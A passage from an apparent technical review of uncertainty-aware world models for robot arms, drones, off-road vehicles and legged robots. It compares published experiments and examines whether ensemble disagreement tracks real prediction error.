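The spread of the value networks' estimates is an indirect measure of uncertainty about the world model. Feng and colleagues chose it because an ensemble of complete world models would take more computing time. The planner has only one network for predicting the next state, so all five value networks evaluate the same prediction. If that network wrongly predicts that the gripper will close firmly around a pot, the predicted state looks like an ordinary successful grasp. All five value networks may then give it a high value, and the penalty will be close to zero.

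The value networks can also disagree about a movement whose physical outcome the model predicts correctly, for example because the arm has rarely earned a reward from that position. The penalty still discourages that movement.

### Force limits during practice

A robot arm can press too hard even when its planner predicts with low uncertainty that the action will succeed. *MoDem-V2* (Lancaster, Hansen and colleagues, 2023) counted instances of excessive force. An earlier planner, MoDem, explored so aggressively while learning to push a block up a slope with a physical Franka arm that it triggered a safety fault within the first two practice episodes.

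MoDem-V2 makes three changes. It considers actions close to those of an imitation policy, transfers control from that policy to the planner gradually, and subtracts the spread of several value estimates from each plan's score. Starting from ten demonstrations per task, the physical arm learned to push objects on a table and up a slope, lift a juice container out of a bin, and turn a bottle upright in its hand. MoDem-V2 outperformed the initial imitation policy with about two hours of practice data or less.

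In simulation, Lancaster and colleagues counted a safety violation when the arm exceeded its torque limits or pressed with more than 100 newtons. They added each change to MoDem separately. The uncertainty-aware ensemble generally reduced violations, but increased them in the bin-picking task. Gradual transfer was generally safer than the ensemble but usually learned more slowly. The ensemble also changes how the planner estimates values, so even this test doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. But it suggests that controlling how quickly the planner takes over can matter more for safety than penalizing uncertain values.

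In *MOTO* (2023), Rafailov, Hatch and colleagues removed only the penalty, in a simulated kitchen where an arm had to operate four objects. Their penalty measures disagreement about the next latent state, which is closer to uncertainty about the world model. MOTO completed all four steps in 100% of episodes when the recordings included complete demonstrations, and in 90.5% when they did not. Without the penalty, it did worse in both cases, especially the second, where the arm had to combine skills in a way that no recording showed.

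That result came after 500,000 steps of simulated practice, far more than the xArm's 20 attempts. Rafailov and colleagues still warn that too much pessimism can prevent exploration, particularly when the recordings are poor or incomplete. They also found that versions with neither the penalty nor a term that favours successful recorded actions learned to smash the light switch with the robot's head. This movement can earn the full reward, so it would not show up in success rates alone.

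### Predicting when a person would take over

A person supervising the robot's practice can supply another warning signal. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a Franka arm with a 16-joint hand while an operator stood ready with a foot pedal. The operator took control when the hand had lost its grip or was about to drop an object or leave its workspace. Their system, WHIRL, starts with an imitation policy trained on 15 to 30 demonstrations and learns small corrections to the policy's actions.

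WHIRL's world model predicts whether the operator will take over at the next step. Training the policy favours actions with a high value of

$$J=\hat r-\hat d-0.4\,\hat p-u$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $\hat d$ the predicted probability that the attempt will end, $\hat p$ the predicted probability of a takeover, and $u$ the disagreement among five networks that predict the next latent state.

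The last two terms can detect different dangers. If the hand has often held an object by a slippery corner, the networks' predictions may agree, but the operator's past takeovers show that the grip is risky. If the grip is entirely new, the takeover prediction may be wrong, and disagreement between the networks is more likely to give a warning.

However, the disagreement penalty probably has little direct effect. WHIRL multiplies $J$ by a factor that falls as disagreement rises:

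$$g=\frac{1}{1+e^{(u-0.03)/0.01}}$$

The factor is 0.88 at $u=0.01$ and 0.12 at $u=0.05$. At $u=0.05$, the penalty contributes only about 0.006 to the training objective, whereas a 50% chance of a takeover at $u=0.01$ contributes about 0.18. Disagreement therefore mainly reduces how much unreliable predictions influence training.

The table shows success rates after training, with the pedal disabled. "Reinforcement learning without a world model" starts from the same imitation policy as WHIRL and, like WHIRL, learns corrections by trial and error with operator takeovers.

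| Task | Trials per method | Imitation policy | Reinforcement learning without a world model | WHIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 30 | 66.7% | 83.3% | 100.0% |
| Pick up a LEGO object | 30 | 63.3% | 76.7% | 96.7% |
| Pick and place | 30 | 43.3% | 60.0% | 90.0% |
| Pull a drawer open | 20 | 55.0% | 75.0% | 95.0% |
| Open drawer, insert object, close | 20 | 35.0% | 60.0% | 85.0% |

WHIRL succeeded in 122 of 130 trials, compared with 93 of 130 without the world model. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but each result comes from one training run. The operator also knew which method was running, which could have influenced the takeovers during training. The tests varied object positions within the training area but included no new objects or layouts.

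WHIRL also needed less help. By the end of drawer training, the operator controlled 1.8% of recent steps, compared with 11.3% without the world model. In an ablation on the LEGO and drawer tasks, Yin and colleagues removed either the takeover term or the whole world model, and both changes meant the arm took longer to train before it needed almost no help. They never removed the disagreement term alone, so the experiment supports the use of predicted takeovers but can't show whether the uncertainty penalty helped.

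A predicted takeover also reflects one operator's habits. A more nervous operator would press the pedal earlier and teach the policy to avoid more states, including safe ones. Yin and colleagues therefore keep the prediction out of the reward and the value estimates, and warn that changing operators may require recalibration.

### Relying less on distant predictions

Du, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ELVIS*, use uncertainty to decide how much a planner should rely on the later part of a rollout. Unlike the other arms in this section, theirs learned only in simulation and did not continue learning on the physical task. Its planner computes the return from step $t$ as

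$$G_t=\hat r_t+\gamma\big[(1-w_t)\,\mu_{t+1}+w_t\,G_{t+1}\big]$$

Here $\mu_{t+1}$ is the average of several value networks' estimates at the next state, and $G_{t+1}$ is the return calculated from the rest of the rollout. The weight $w_t$ falls when $\mu_t+\beta\sigma_t$ is high, where $\sigma_t$ is the spread of the value estimates and $\beta$ sets how much that spread counts. The planner then relies more on the value networks and less on distant predictions.

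This weighting can raise a plan's score as well as lower it, so it is not an uncertainty penalty. Suppose the next reward is 1, the value networks' average is 5, and discounting is negligible. If the rest of the rollout has an estimated value of 9, reducing $w_t$ from 0.9 to 0.5 lowers the score from 9.6 to 8.0. If the estimated value is only 2, the same change raises the score from 3.3 to 4.5. The weight also falls when all the networks give similarly high values, so it doesn't respond to uncertainty alone.

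The physical task was to spray sand evenly onto a surface while dust hid parts of it from the camera. Du and colleagues ran five trials per method. Lower values are better in every column.

| Method | Surface roughness (mm) | Highest to lowest point (mm) | Wasted sand (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELVIS | 2.2 ± 0.4 | 17.5 ± 0.5 | 6.3 ± 1.1 |
| DreamerV3 | 9.3 ± 0.4 | 52.3 ± 1.1 | 25.1 ± 0.7 |
| TD-MPC2 | 16.3 ± 0.3 | 69.6 ± 2.1 | 47.2 ± 1.4 |

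The differences are large compared with the variation between trials, but they don't isolate the effect of the uncertainty estimate, because the systems also differ in other ways. TD-MPC2 uses a short stack of recent images and lacks ELVIS's longer memory, which matters when dust hides the surface. DreamerV3 has such a memory but does not plan while acting. ELVIS also maintains several alternative plans during its search. Du and colleagues tested a version without the uncertainty mechanism only on 14 simulated control tasks, where the average score dropped considerably. Shortening the planning horizon from 15 steps to 5 also lowered the score.

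## Tests on physical vehicles and walking robots

A moving vehicle can slow down when its predictions become unreliable, so that a collision does less damage. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) produced this behavior by adding an uncertainty term to the cost of each plan, and tested it on a small drone and a model car. With the term, the drone had fewer fast collisions while it learned but never quite reached its target speed. The car had 13% fewer fast collisions and drove about as fast as it did without the term.

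### A drone and a model car that slow down when unsure

Kahn and colleagues' network takes a camera image and a planned sequence of commands and predicts whether the robot will collide in the next 1.5 seconds (drone) or two seconds (car). It is narrower than a world model because it does not predict the next state. At each step, a model-predictive controller uses the network to compare 190 possible straight flights or 49 possible curved drives at various speeds.

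To estimate uncertainty, the program combines an ensemble with dropout sampling. Each network gives a plan a score $f$, which the logistic function $L(y)=1/(1+e^{-y})$ turns into a probability. The program raises the average score by $\lambda$ times the spread before it does this conversion:

$$\tilde P=L\big(\operatorname{mean}(f)+\lambda\,\operatorname{std}(f)\big)$$

The collision cost is a weight times $\tilde P$ times the square of the speed. Suppose the average score is −3, which corresponds to a collision probability of about 5%, and $\lambda=2$. Then $\tilde P$ is 8% if the spread is 0.25, as it might be in a familiar corridor, and 73% if the spread is 2, as it might be in an unfamiliar one. Suppose also that a drone has a target speed of 1.6 metres per second, a collision weight of 1, and a second cost equal to the square of its shortfall from the target speed. The total cost is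 lowest at 1.49 metres per second in the familiar corridor and 0.92 in the unfamiliar one.

The spread has to be computed from the scores, because disagreement is hard to see in probabilities near zero. Scores of −4 and −10 are far apart, but both correspond to a collision probability below 2%.

In simulation, a drone with a target speed of 0.5 metres per second learned to avoid a single cylinder. Without the uncertainty term, it came close to the target speed but crashed at high speed during training. With the term, its crashes were slower, though a large $\lambda$ also lowered its final speed.

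Kahn and colleagues then tested whether the drone needed an uncertainty estimate or just more caution. They replaced the estimate with a constant, which makes every plan look riskier by the same amount. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made training no safer and reduced task performance. A constant of 100 made training much safer, but the drone became far too slow. This test is better evidence for the estimate than most driving experiments offer, but it was run only in simulation.

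The physical drone, a Parrot Bebop 2, had to fly around one obstacle at 1.6 metres per second. It started with six demonstrations by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes, and then practised for five rounds. Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment five times for each setting. With $\lambda=2$, the drone had substantially fewer collisions than with $\lambda=0$, especially at higher speeds, but the paper gives the counts only in a plot. Many of these collisions may have been near misses, because the pilot took over when a crash seemed imminent and the program recorded each takeover as a collision.

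The drone with the uncertainty term also took longer to approach the target speed and finished below it. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the estimate may have been too pessimistic, or that the drone may have settled into flying slowly and never tried anything better. The second explanation involves the same conflict between caution and learning that affects robot arms.

The one-tenth-scale model car had a target speed of 1.2 metres per second. No pilot intervened, so it hit obstacles at full speed, and switches on its front bumper recorded each impact. With $\lambda=1$, the car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second than with $\lambda=0$. By the end of training, both versions completed almost 70% of runs without a collision.

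The 13% drop in fast crashes is weak evidence. Each setting had two experiments of about 200 runs each, and a run ended at the first collision. Even if half of the roughly 400 runs without the uncertainty term had ended in a fast crash, a 13% drop would mean 174 crashes instead of 200, which could be due to chance.

### Off-road driving with a penalty and a limit

Slowing down also helps on rough ground, where the danger is rolling over. In *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2023) compared several ways to penalize uncertainty in off-road driving. All of their published measurements come from simulators, mainly one that reproduces a Land Rover Defender in detail. They report in the appendix that the method also worked on physical off-road vehicles, but give no figures.

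The program earns a bonus for uncertain actions while it collects training data and a penalty for them afterwards. The bonus depends on how much five networks disagree about an action, measured with the same divergence as in UNISafe. The program collected data in 300 rounds of about 30 seconds, 2.5 hours of driving in total. A version whose bonus also counted random variation improved at first but did worse on a race track after 100 rounds. Kim and colleagues suspect that it kept collecting similar data about ordinary driving.

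After training, the bonus becomes a penalty on the total spread of the predictions, $U$, including chance. Kim and colleagues argue that a vehicle should avoid an unpredictable outcome whatever the reason for the unpredictability. Their main version adds

$$1000\,U+10{,}000\cdot\mathbb 1[U>0.15]$$

to the cost of each predicted step, where the indicator $\mathbb 1$ is 1 above the limit and 0 otherwise. An uncertainty of 0.14 therefore costs 140, while 0.16 costs 10,160. The cost of crossing the limit is as large as that of leaving the track, but it is still a cost rather than a veto. If every route crosses the limit, the planner can still choose one.

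The test course had large bumps, rough patches and obstacles such as trees, and the target speed was 30 kilometres per hour. The table shows how violently the vehicle moved.

| Planner | Peak vertical acceleration (m/s²) | Average roll rate (rad/s) | Peak roll rate (rad/s) | Peak pitch rate (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to uncertainty | 28.2 | 0.28 | 2.46 | 1.10 |
| Linear penalty | 23.3 | 0.33 | 2.06 | 2.22 |
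| Linear penalty and limit | 9.4 | 0.21 | 1.56 | 1.15 |
| Stricter limit only (0.02) | 10.6 | 0.14 | 1.60 | 1.11 |

The paper labels the values in the acceleration column as vertical speeds in metres per second. But a car driving at about 8 metres per second can't rise at 28, so the labels for speed and acceleration appear to be swapped.

With the indifferent planner, the vehicle kept to the target speed and avoided the obstacles, but it drove over large bumps and eventually overturned. The linear penalty led the vehicle around those bumps but not the largest one on the course. With the limit added, the vehicle slowed before the largest bump and took a detour. Kim and colleagues report neither completion rates nor average speeds for the planners, so it is unclear how much longer the cautious planners took.

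The limit had a larger effect than the linear penalty, which lowered some measures of impact and raised others. However, Kim and colleagues tried only one linear weight, and a larger one might have worked as well as the limit.

The vehicle also probably did not need an uncertainty estimate to avoid the bumps. The world model predicts forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate, but not roll or pitch, so the planner without an uncertainty cost could not predict that a bump would tip the vehicle over. The uncertainty cost steered the vehicle away from bumps because the model's predictions spread out on rough ground.

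*Learning Terrain-Aware Kinodynamic Model for Autonomous Off-Road Rally Driving* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses a more complete world model that also predicts roll, pitch and vertical motion, which lets the planner penalize danger directly. The planner adds separate penalties for steep angles, impact force and uncertainty. It outperformed a baseline and drove without losing control, but only on a simulated track, and it is hard to tell how much the uncertainty penalty contributed because it was combined with the others.

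### Walking robots trained inside a world model

The drone and the off-road vehicle planned as they moved. The highway policy MPUR instead learned entirely inside a penalized world model, but it never drove a physical car. This section includes walking robots because researchers have used them to test that kind of training on hardware, although walking differs from both driving and manipulation. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, by a team at ETH Zurich, describes the test.

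The team's world model, RWM-U, takes as input the last 32 states and actions, which cover 0.64 seconds of movement. For the four-legged ANYmal D, each state has 45 numbers, including the body's speed and the angle, speed and torque of every joint. A shared network summarizes this history, and five small output networks, called heads, each predict the next state. The average of their predictions becomes the next input, and the variance between them is the uncertainty $u$.

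The policy's penalized reward is $r-\lambda u$, as in MOPO. The reward $r$ is high when the robot moves at the commanded speed, and lower when it tilts, jerks its joints or touches something with the wrong part of its body. The rollouts last 100 steps, or two seconds, which is far longer than MOPO's and long enough for a stumble to become a fall. Each round of training simulates 4,096 copies of the robot at once inside the world model, which adds up to about 237 days of predicted walking over 2,500 rounds.

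The weight $\lambda$ had a large effect on the policy's behavior. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 or below, the policy earned a high predicted reward but often collided with things or failed to walk when the team tested it outside the world model. At 2.0 and above, it stood still or made small, useless movements. At 1.0, it walked well. The team saw the same pattern on the physical ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1 at 0.2, 1.0 and 2.0.

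The usable range of $\lambda$ is narrow, since both failures occurred within a tenfold change. The predicted reward can't be used to choose the right value, because it was high for the policies that failed. The team learned which values worked by running the finished policies, which is risky if a bad policy can break the machine. The paper shows photographs and videos of the physical comparison but doesn't report how many falls or collisions occurred.

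It does give scores for the physical ANYmal D with different mixtures of simulated and real recordings. The scores are scaled so that higher is better.

| Training data or policy | Score on the physical robot |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 simulated steps | 0.82 ± 0.02 |
| 800,000 simulated, 200,000 real | 0.91 ± 0.03 |
| 600,000 simulated, 400,000 real | 0.78 ± 0.02 |
| 400,000 simulated, 600,000 real | 0.59 ± 0.04 |
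| Policy that collected the real data | 0.79 ± 0.02 |
| Policy trained directly in a tuned simulator | 0.88 ± 0.01 |

The best mixture beat the policy that had collected the data and scored slightly higher than one trained directly in a carefully tuned simulator. This shows that a policy trained inside a penalized world model can work on a physical machine. These results don't measure the penalty's effect, because the table contains no unpenalized version.

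The scores fell when more than a fifth of the data was real. The team attributes this to real recordings containing few risky movements, so the model learns too little about how a robot falls. But according to the paper's appendix, the team collected only 200,000 real steps, about an hour of walking, while the table lists 400,000 and 600,000. If the larger amounts are copies of the same hour, the drop may come from repetition rather than from using real data.

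The team compared training with and without the uncertainty penalty only in simulation, using walking robots and a Franka arm that had to move its gripper to a target position. On the walking tasks, the same training algorithm without the uncertainty estimate produced policies that fell or collided. Leaving out the estimate did much less harm on the arm task, if the recordings covered enough movements. The arm task involved no grasping or objects, so it is a limited test of manipulation.

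The penalty was not enough by itself. The team also trained policies with the original MOPO, using the same world model and penalty but a different learning algorithm. These policies did reasonably well on the arm task but much worse at walking. The newer version uses PPO, an algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in each round.

A single weight also has to suit all 100 steps of a rollout, but Singh (2026) found in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* that the heads' disagreement increasingly understates the error as the rollout continues.

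### Stopping rollouts early

Disagreement can also control how the world model learns. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* trains the model on rollouts of 4 to 32 steps, ending each one early if the five heads disagree too much. After a short warm-up, the program sets the limit to the typical disagreement measured two steps ahead. As the model improves, the heads agree for longer, so the rollouts grow.

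On simulated ANYmal recordings, the adaptive method reached the accuracy of fixed 32-step training with 72% fewer rollout steps (924 against 3,250). Most of the saving comes from shorter rollouts, since fixed eight-step training saved 66%. But the fixed eight-step model was less accurate over long predictions. Its error 160 steps ahead was 0.458, compared with 0.429 for fixed 32-step training and 0.389 for the adaptive method.

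Another control recorded the rollout lengths from an adaptive run and used them to train a new model that ignored uncertainty. The new model was just as accurate. The benefit therefore comes from starting with short rollouts and lengthening them later, and disagreement is a convenient way to find a good schedule.

The same paper trained walking policies in both kinds of world model and found no clear difference between them. All of these tests were run in simulation. They partly reproduced the effect of $\lambda$, because the gap between predicted and simulated reward shrank as the penalty grew. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better walking, because a robot that stands still is easy to predict and earns little reward in both the world model and the simulator.

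The paper also tested the public RWM-U model on its own ANYmal recordings. The model's predictions were about as inaccurate as always guessing the average state. So a world model may fail on different recordings of the same type of robot.

### What the physical trials added and lacked

When simulators imitate sensor noise, engineers choose its size and form. Kim and colleagues, for example, added 10% noise to the speeds their planner received. On a physical robot, feet and wheels slip, motors respond late, and position estimates drift in ways that nobody specified. The ANYmal scores suggest that these details matter, since replacing a fifth of the simulated data with an hour of real walking raised the score from 0.82 to 0.91.

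The physical drone sent its images to a laptop, which had to return a command every half second. Kahn and colleagues therefore cut the ensemble from 50 networks in simulation to five on the physical robots. This made the uncertainty estimate noisier than the one that had worked in simulation. If dropout is ignored, a spread calculated from five networks has a typical error of about 35%, compared with 10% for 50 networks.

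None of the physical results with published figures involved other road users. The drone and the model car faced only stationary obstacles, so neither had to predict whether someone else would brake or give way. While the ANYmal collected data, it stayed inside a marked rectangle that a person could move with a joystick. The program rejected any command that would take the robot outside the rectangle, and this rule was fixed rather than based on uncertainty.

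The tests also involved little driving. Each run of the model car lasted at most five seconds, and then a person returned it to a starting point. At its target speed, the car could have covered only about two kilometres in the two experiments for each setting. Showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle crashes less than once per 1,000 kilometres requires about 3,000 kilometres of driving without a crash.

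The papers also report no measured physical test in which conditions changed unexpectedly, such as a heavier load, a wet floor or a dirty camera. The model car and the walking robot would probably respond differently to such changes. The model car recalculates its uncertainty at every step, so it could slow down if the networks began to disagree. The walking policy, like MPUR, uses uncertainty only during training, so it could not respond to any disagreement the world model's heads would have shown about the new conditions.

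## Checks of whether the uncertainty estimate tracks real error

A car that updates its uncertainty estimate as it drives can slow down on a wet road only if the estimate rises there. Most experiments test complete systems, which makes it hard to tell whether the estimate tracks real error. Khan and Šiljak tested the estimate separately by comparing ensemble disagreement with physical error in a simulated pushing task. On a slippery floor, the error rose 2.79-fold, while disagreement fell by 23%.

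### A slippery floor and a change of lighting

In the Push-T task, a round pusher moves a T-shaped block across a flat surface. The world model is DINO-WM, which predicts image features. Khan and Šiljak trained three predictors on 4,000 recorded episodes and measured how much the predictors disagreed. Because the features have no physical units, Khan and Šiljak also trained a small network to read the block's position from them. The physical error is the distance between the predicted and real positions, in pixels. The block is 120 pixels wide.

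The test used 200 pairs of rollouts. Both rollouts in a pair had the same starting state and actions, but the conditions changed partway through one of them. At every step, the predictors received the last three real images and predicted one step ahead. The table shows each quantity as a multiple of its value in the unchanged rollout.

| Change | Physical error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 0.77 |
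| More friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| Sudden 80-pixel shove | 11.2 | 1.00 |
| Different lighting | 1.04 | 1.13 |

The lighting does not affect how the block moves. The 1.04 arises because the position-reading network is slightly less accurate on the relit images. Yet the lighting change raised disagreement more than any physical change did. The figures for the shove were measured as it happened, before the predictors had received an image of the displaced block. Two steps later, after they had received one, disagreement was down to 0.74.

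An alarm based on disagreement would therefore have been less likely to go off on the slippery floor. A threshold that flagged 5% of unchanged rollouts flagged only 2% of the slippery ones.

Disagreement fell on the slippery floor even though the block moved almost twice as far there, which would normally raise disagreement. When Khan and Šiljak compared only steps with similar motion, disagreement fell even more.

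### Why the predictors missed the change

The images did contain signs of the slippery floor. Khan and Šiljak trained a simple classifier on the same features, and it could pick out the slippery sequence from a pair of one slippery and one normal sequence 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

They then tested whether the predictors used the block's motion by replacing the two earlier images with copies of the current one. On the slippery floor, the block typically slid 46 pixels over the three images, and the copies removed all evidence of this slide. The three predictors' errors in feature space rose by only 2% to 3%, and the error of the original, fully trained DINO-WM predictor fell by 2.5%. Replacing the earlier images with ones from a different rollout raised the errors by 6% to 65%. The predictions thus depended on the content of the earlier images, but hardly at all on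 the block's motion between them.

All three predictors made the same mistake on the slippery floor, probably because of their training data. On the normal floor, the block moves only while the pusher touches it, so the current image and the next action almost determine what happens. Friction was also the same in every recording. A predictor could therefore do well in training without learning to infer friction from the block's response. More predictors trained in the same way would probably not have produced more disagreement.

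Khan and Šiljak expect that training with varied friction would fix this problem, but that the same problem would remain for other properties that stay constant in the recordings. A more general remedy would be a predictor that infers the current physics from recent movement. Some walking robots already estimate friction and load from about half a second of movement, but Khan and Šiljak have not tested whether such estimates would make disagreement more informative.

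Disagreement is much better suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs than familiar inputs with unfamiliar consequences. Fresh snow on a road, for example, changes the camera image even where the tyres still grip. Black ice is harder to detect this way because it can look like an ordinary wet road, even though the same steering command has a different result.

This evidence comes from one simulated task and three predictors trained for only about 5% as many steps as the original. Better training could change how often an alarm goes off. The image-replacement test is stronger evidence, because it gave much the same result with the fully trained predictor.

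Other world models may respond better to changed physics. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict a distribution over the next latent state from past images and actions. On Push-T, its predicted uncertainty generally rose when they recoloured the block and when they halved or removed its friction. However, they chose disturbances that made the task fail, so the model may have responded to unusual positions later in the run rather than to the friction itself.

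### How the ranking changes over a rollout

Disagreement was more useful under familiar conditions. Its rank correlation with physical error was 0.56 one step ahead but had fallen to 0.22 by the fifteenth predicted step. The drop matters because a planner usually applies an uncertainty penalty to a whole rollout. Supplying three real images at the start instead of one made no difference.

Averages over a whole rollout can hide this decline. Both disagreement and error tend to grow with time, so they can appear closely related even if disagreement doesn't show which of two predictions made equally far ahead is worse. When Khan and Šiljak pooled all the steps, the step number alone was as good as disagreement at ranking physical errors.

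In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested recurrent world models of the kind used in Dreamer, training five models on each of four simulated control tasks. They measured uncertainty as the disagreement among an ensemble of five networks, and compared the body positions predicted over 50 steps with those the same actions produced in the simulator. In rollouts from unfamiliar states, disagreement started high but soon fell to the level seen in rollouts from familiar states, while the position error accumulated.

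Berger and colleagues attribute this to the model's predictions drifting back towards situations common in the training data. In the example of the swerving car, such a model might predict a few strange positions and then ordinary driving in the next lane. The networks' predictions would then agree, although the real car would already have hit the barrier. Berger and colleagues also found that the models systematically overestimated rewards, perhaps because familiar situations were often successful ones.

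Disagreement may have fallen early partly because they chose the starting states with the highest disagreement, and extreme values tend to be followed by less extreme ones. This can't explain the result for familiar starting states, where error grew while disagreement stayed low. Khan and Šiljak did not see the same drift in DINO-WM, where disagreement kept growing with the length of the rollout but became worse at ranking errors.

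How well disagreement tracks error also depends on the choice of actions. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested five predictors that use the same type of pretrained image features as DINO-WM, on a simulated running robot. Disagreement had a correlation of 0.678 with errors in the predicted features when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but only 0.027, consistent with no relationship, when the actions were random. A planner's search can propose many actions that no trained policy would take, so the correlation during planning may be closer to the lower figure.

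Vakalis tried to improve the ranking by giving equal weight to disagreement and distance from the training data. This helped slightly on the models for which she designed the score, but not on two other kinds of world model:

| World model | Disagreement | Combined score | Distance from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.776 | 0.756 | 0.521 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.417 | 0.388 | 0.140 |

Disagreement was the best of the three measures, which is some evidence for preferring it to a measure of novelty, but both comparisons used the same simulated task.

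Model exploitation, in which planning favors actions that the model wrongly predicts will do well, is a harder test. Lu and colleagues created such cases by training policies without an uncertainty penalty and selecting those whose performance the model overestimated most. They then replayed the predicted states and actions in the simulator to measure the real errors. For the half-cheetah, the ensemble's standard deviation had a rank correlation of 0.61 with error on these rollouts, compared with 0.82 on recordings from other policies. For a hopping robot, the correlation was 0.79 in both tests. Ensemble disagreement can therefore still track error when a policy exploits the model, though how well it does so varies by robot.

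LOMPO's measure, the variance of the networks' log-likelihoods, did much worse on the half-cheetah, with correlations of 0.13 on the recordings and 0.04 on the exploitative rollouts. Lu and colleagues point out that the measure's designers intended it for a different kind of model. The result therefore doesn't show that it failed in the drawer experiment.

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) provides more favourable evidence. Hansen and Wang trained a video world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks. They then tested three warning signals, including the variation among predictions generated from different random noise, on about 9,000 held-out sequences. All three tracked the real rollout error, but only when divided by the typical amount of motion in the scene. Without this correction, fast movement raised the signals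 even when the predictions were good. The sequences came from the tasks used in training, so the test doesn't cover changed physics.

### Correct ranking with the wrong scale

An uncertainty estimate can rank errors correctly and still greatly understate their size. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* found this in RWM-U, the world model used to train the ANYmal walking policies, by testing the released model on 20 separate stretches of recorded walking. Over 100 steps, the length of the rollouts used in that training, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with error. This figure pools different steps, so it isn't comparable with Khan and Šiljak's 0.22, but disagreement did rank errors better than the step number alone.

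The estimated spread was far too small. Only 4.6% of errors were smaller than one predicted standard deviation, compared with the 68% expected if errors followed a bell curve with the predicted spread. Reaching 68% would require multiplying the spread by 6.6 at the first step and by 31 over the first 100 steps.

The model's design is part of the cause. Its five heads share one network, so 89% of the parameters behind each prediction are identical. Feeding the average prediction back to all the heads also repeatedly erases differences that could otherwise build up. When each head continued from its own predictions instead, the share of errors within one standard deviation rose from 4.6% to 33%. Training five separate networks also helped, but the estimated uncertainty still did not match the real error.

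Tuning the penalty weight corrects for an uncertainty estimate that is too low by a constant factor. If disagreement is always one sixth of the real error, a weight six times larger gives the same penalty as the real error would. But RWM-U's factor is not constant, so a weight that suits the first step is almost five times too small for the 100-step rollout as a whole.

Even so, a good ranking can be enough for the planner to choose correctly. Suppose a cautious plan has a predicted reward of 6, a real error of 1 and a disagreement of 0.1, while a risky plan has a predicted reward of 9, a real error of 10 and a disagreement of 0.3. At $\lambda=10$ the risky plan scores higher, 6 to 5. At $\lambda=20$ the cautious plan scores higher, 4 to 3. Disagreement understates how much worse the risky plan's error is, but the larger weight makes up for it. The larger weight may also make the planner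 reject other plans that would have worked.

A fixed threshold depends more heavily on scale. If engineers set an error limit of 5 and apply it directly to disagreement, both plans pass. They can avoid this mistake by setting the limit from recorded data, as Seo and colleagues did for UNISafe. A limit of 0.25, for example, would accept the cautious plan and reject the risky one.

But that limit is reliable only while the relationship between disagreement and error stays the same. Suppose the floor becomes slippery and both plans change by the factors that Khan and Šiljak measured. The risky plan's real error rises to about 28, but its disagreement falls to 0.23, so the threshold now accepts it. At $\lambda=20$, the penalized planner still chooses the cautious plan, though narrowly (about 4.5 to 4.4), because disagreement fell for both plans. At $\lambda=18$, it would choose the risky plan.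 Good ranking in familiar conditions is therefore not enough for either method when conditions change, but the threshold offers less protection because it checks each plan separately.

Recalibration can partly correct the scale of the uncertainty estimate. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* fitted a separate multiplier for each prediction length on nine recorded episodes and tested it on the tenth. This brought the share of errors within one standard deviation close to the expected 68%. But over 100 steps, only 84% of errors were within two standard deviations, instead of the expected 95%. Large errors, which are the most likely to make a robot fall, remained more common than the estimate implied. Results on newly trained models were mixed. The study covered one robot and trained no policy, so it didn't measure how much the wrong scale affects walking.

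### Uncertainty as a measure of danger

An accurate prediction can also be of a dangerous outcome, as when a world model correctly predicts, with no disagreement, that a robot will drive into a wall. *Learning from World Feedback* tested how well uncertainty predicts collisions in a small navigation simulator. A point-like robot had to cross a flat 10-by-10-metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, which it sensed with 32 simulated laser beams.

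The study trained four world models on the same 200 episodes and used the same planner with each. Over 200 test episodes per model, the robot collided in 38% of episodes when the planner used a three-member ensemble, and in 12% to 18% when it used one of the three single models. The ensemble averaged the predictions of three copies of a model that had an 18% collision rate alone. Its predictions were more accurate than that model's, and it is unclear why it led to so many more collisions. This comparison concerns the ensemble's average prediction, so it isn't evidence about an uncertainty penalty.

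A separate experiment did test such a penalty by adding different risk measures to each plan's cost while keeping the world model and planner fixed. The table shows the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision.

| Measure of risk | Weight 0 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | 26 | 30 | 34 |
| Learned collision predictor | 26 | 16 | 14 |
| Time to collision | 26 | 12 | 11 |
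| Distance to the nearest obstacle | 26 | 4 | 1 |

The rise from 26% to 34% is inconclusive, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 17 percentage points if the two sets of 200 episodes were independent. The test used matching episodes, so the actual interval may be narrower. The uncertainty penalty clearly didn't achieve the reductions that the other measures did.

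The correlation between uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.108. Near moving obstacles it was slightly negative (−0.06), because their movements were easy to predict once the robot had detected them. Uncertainty was higher in parts of the open arena, so the penalty could push the robot away from empty space and towards obstacles.

In the navigation experiment, the planner's cost included only the distance to the goal, the size of the actions and a measure of risk. When uncertainty was the only measure of risk, the cost didn't penalize hitting obstacles. The highway policy MPUR, by contrast, had a separate cost for getting close to other cars, so uncertainty only had to show when the prediction behind that cost was unreliable. The navigation experiment is good evidence that uncertainty can't replace a collision cost, but it doesn't test whether uncertainty is useful alongside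 one.

### Comparing predictions with what happened

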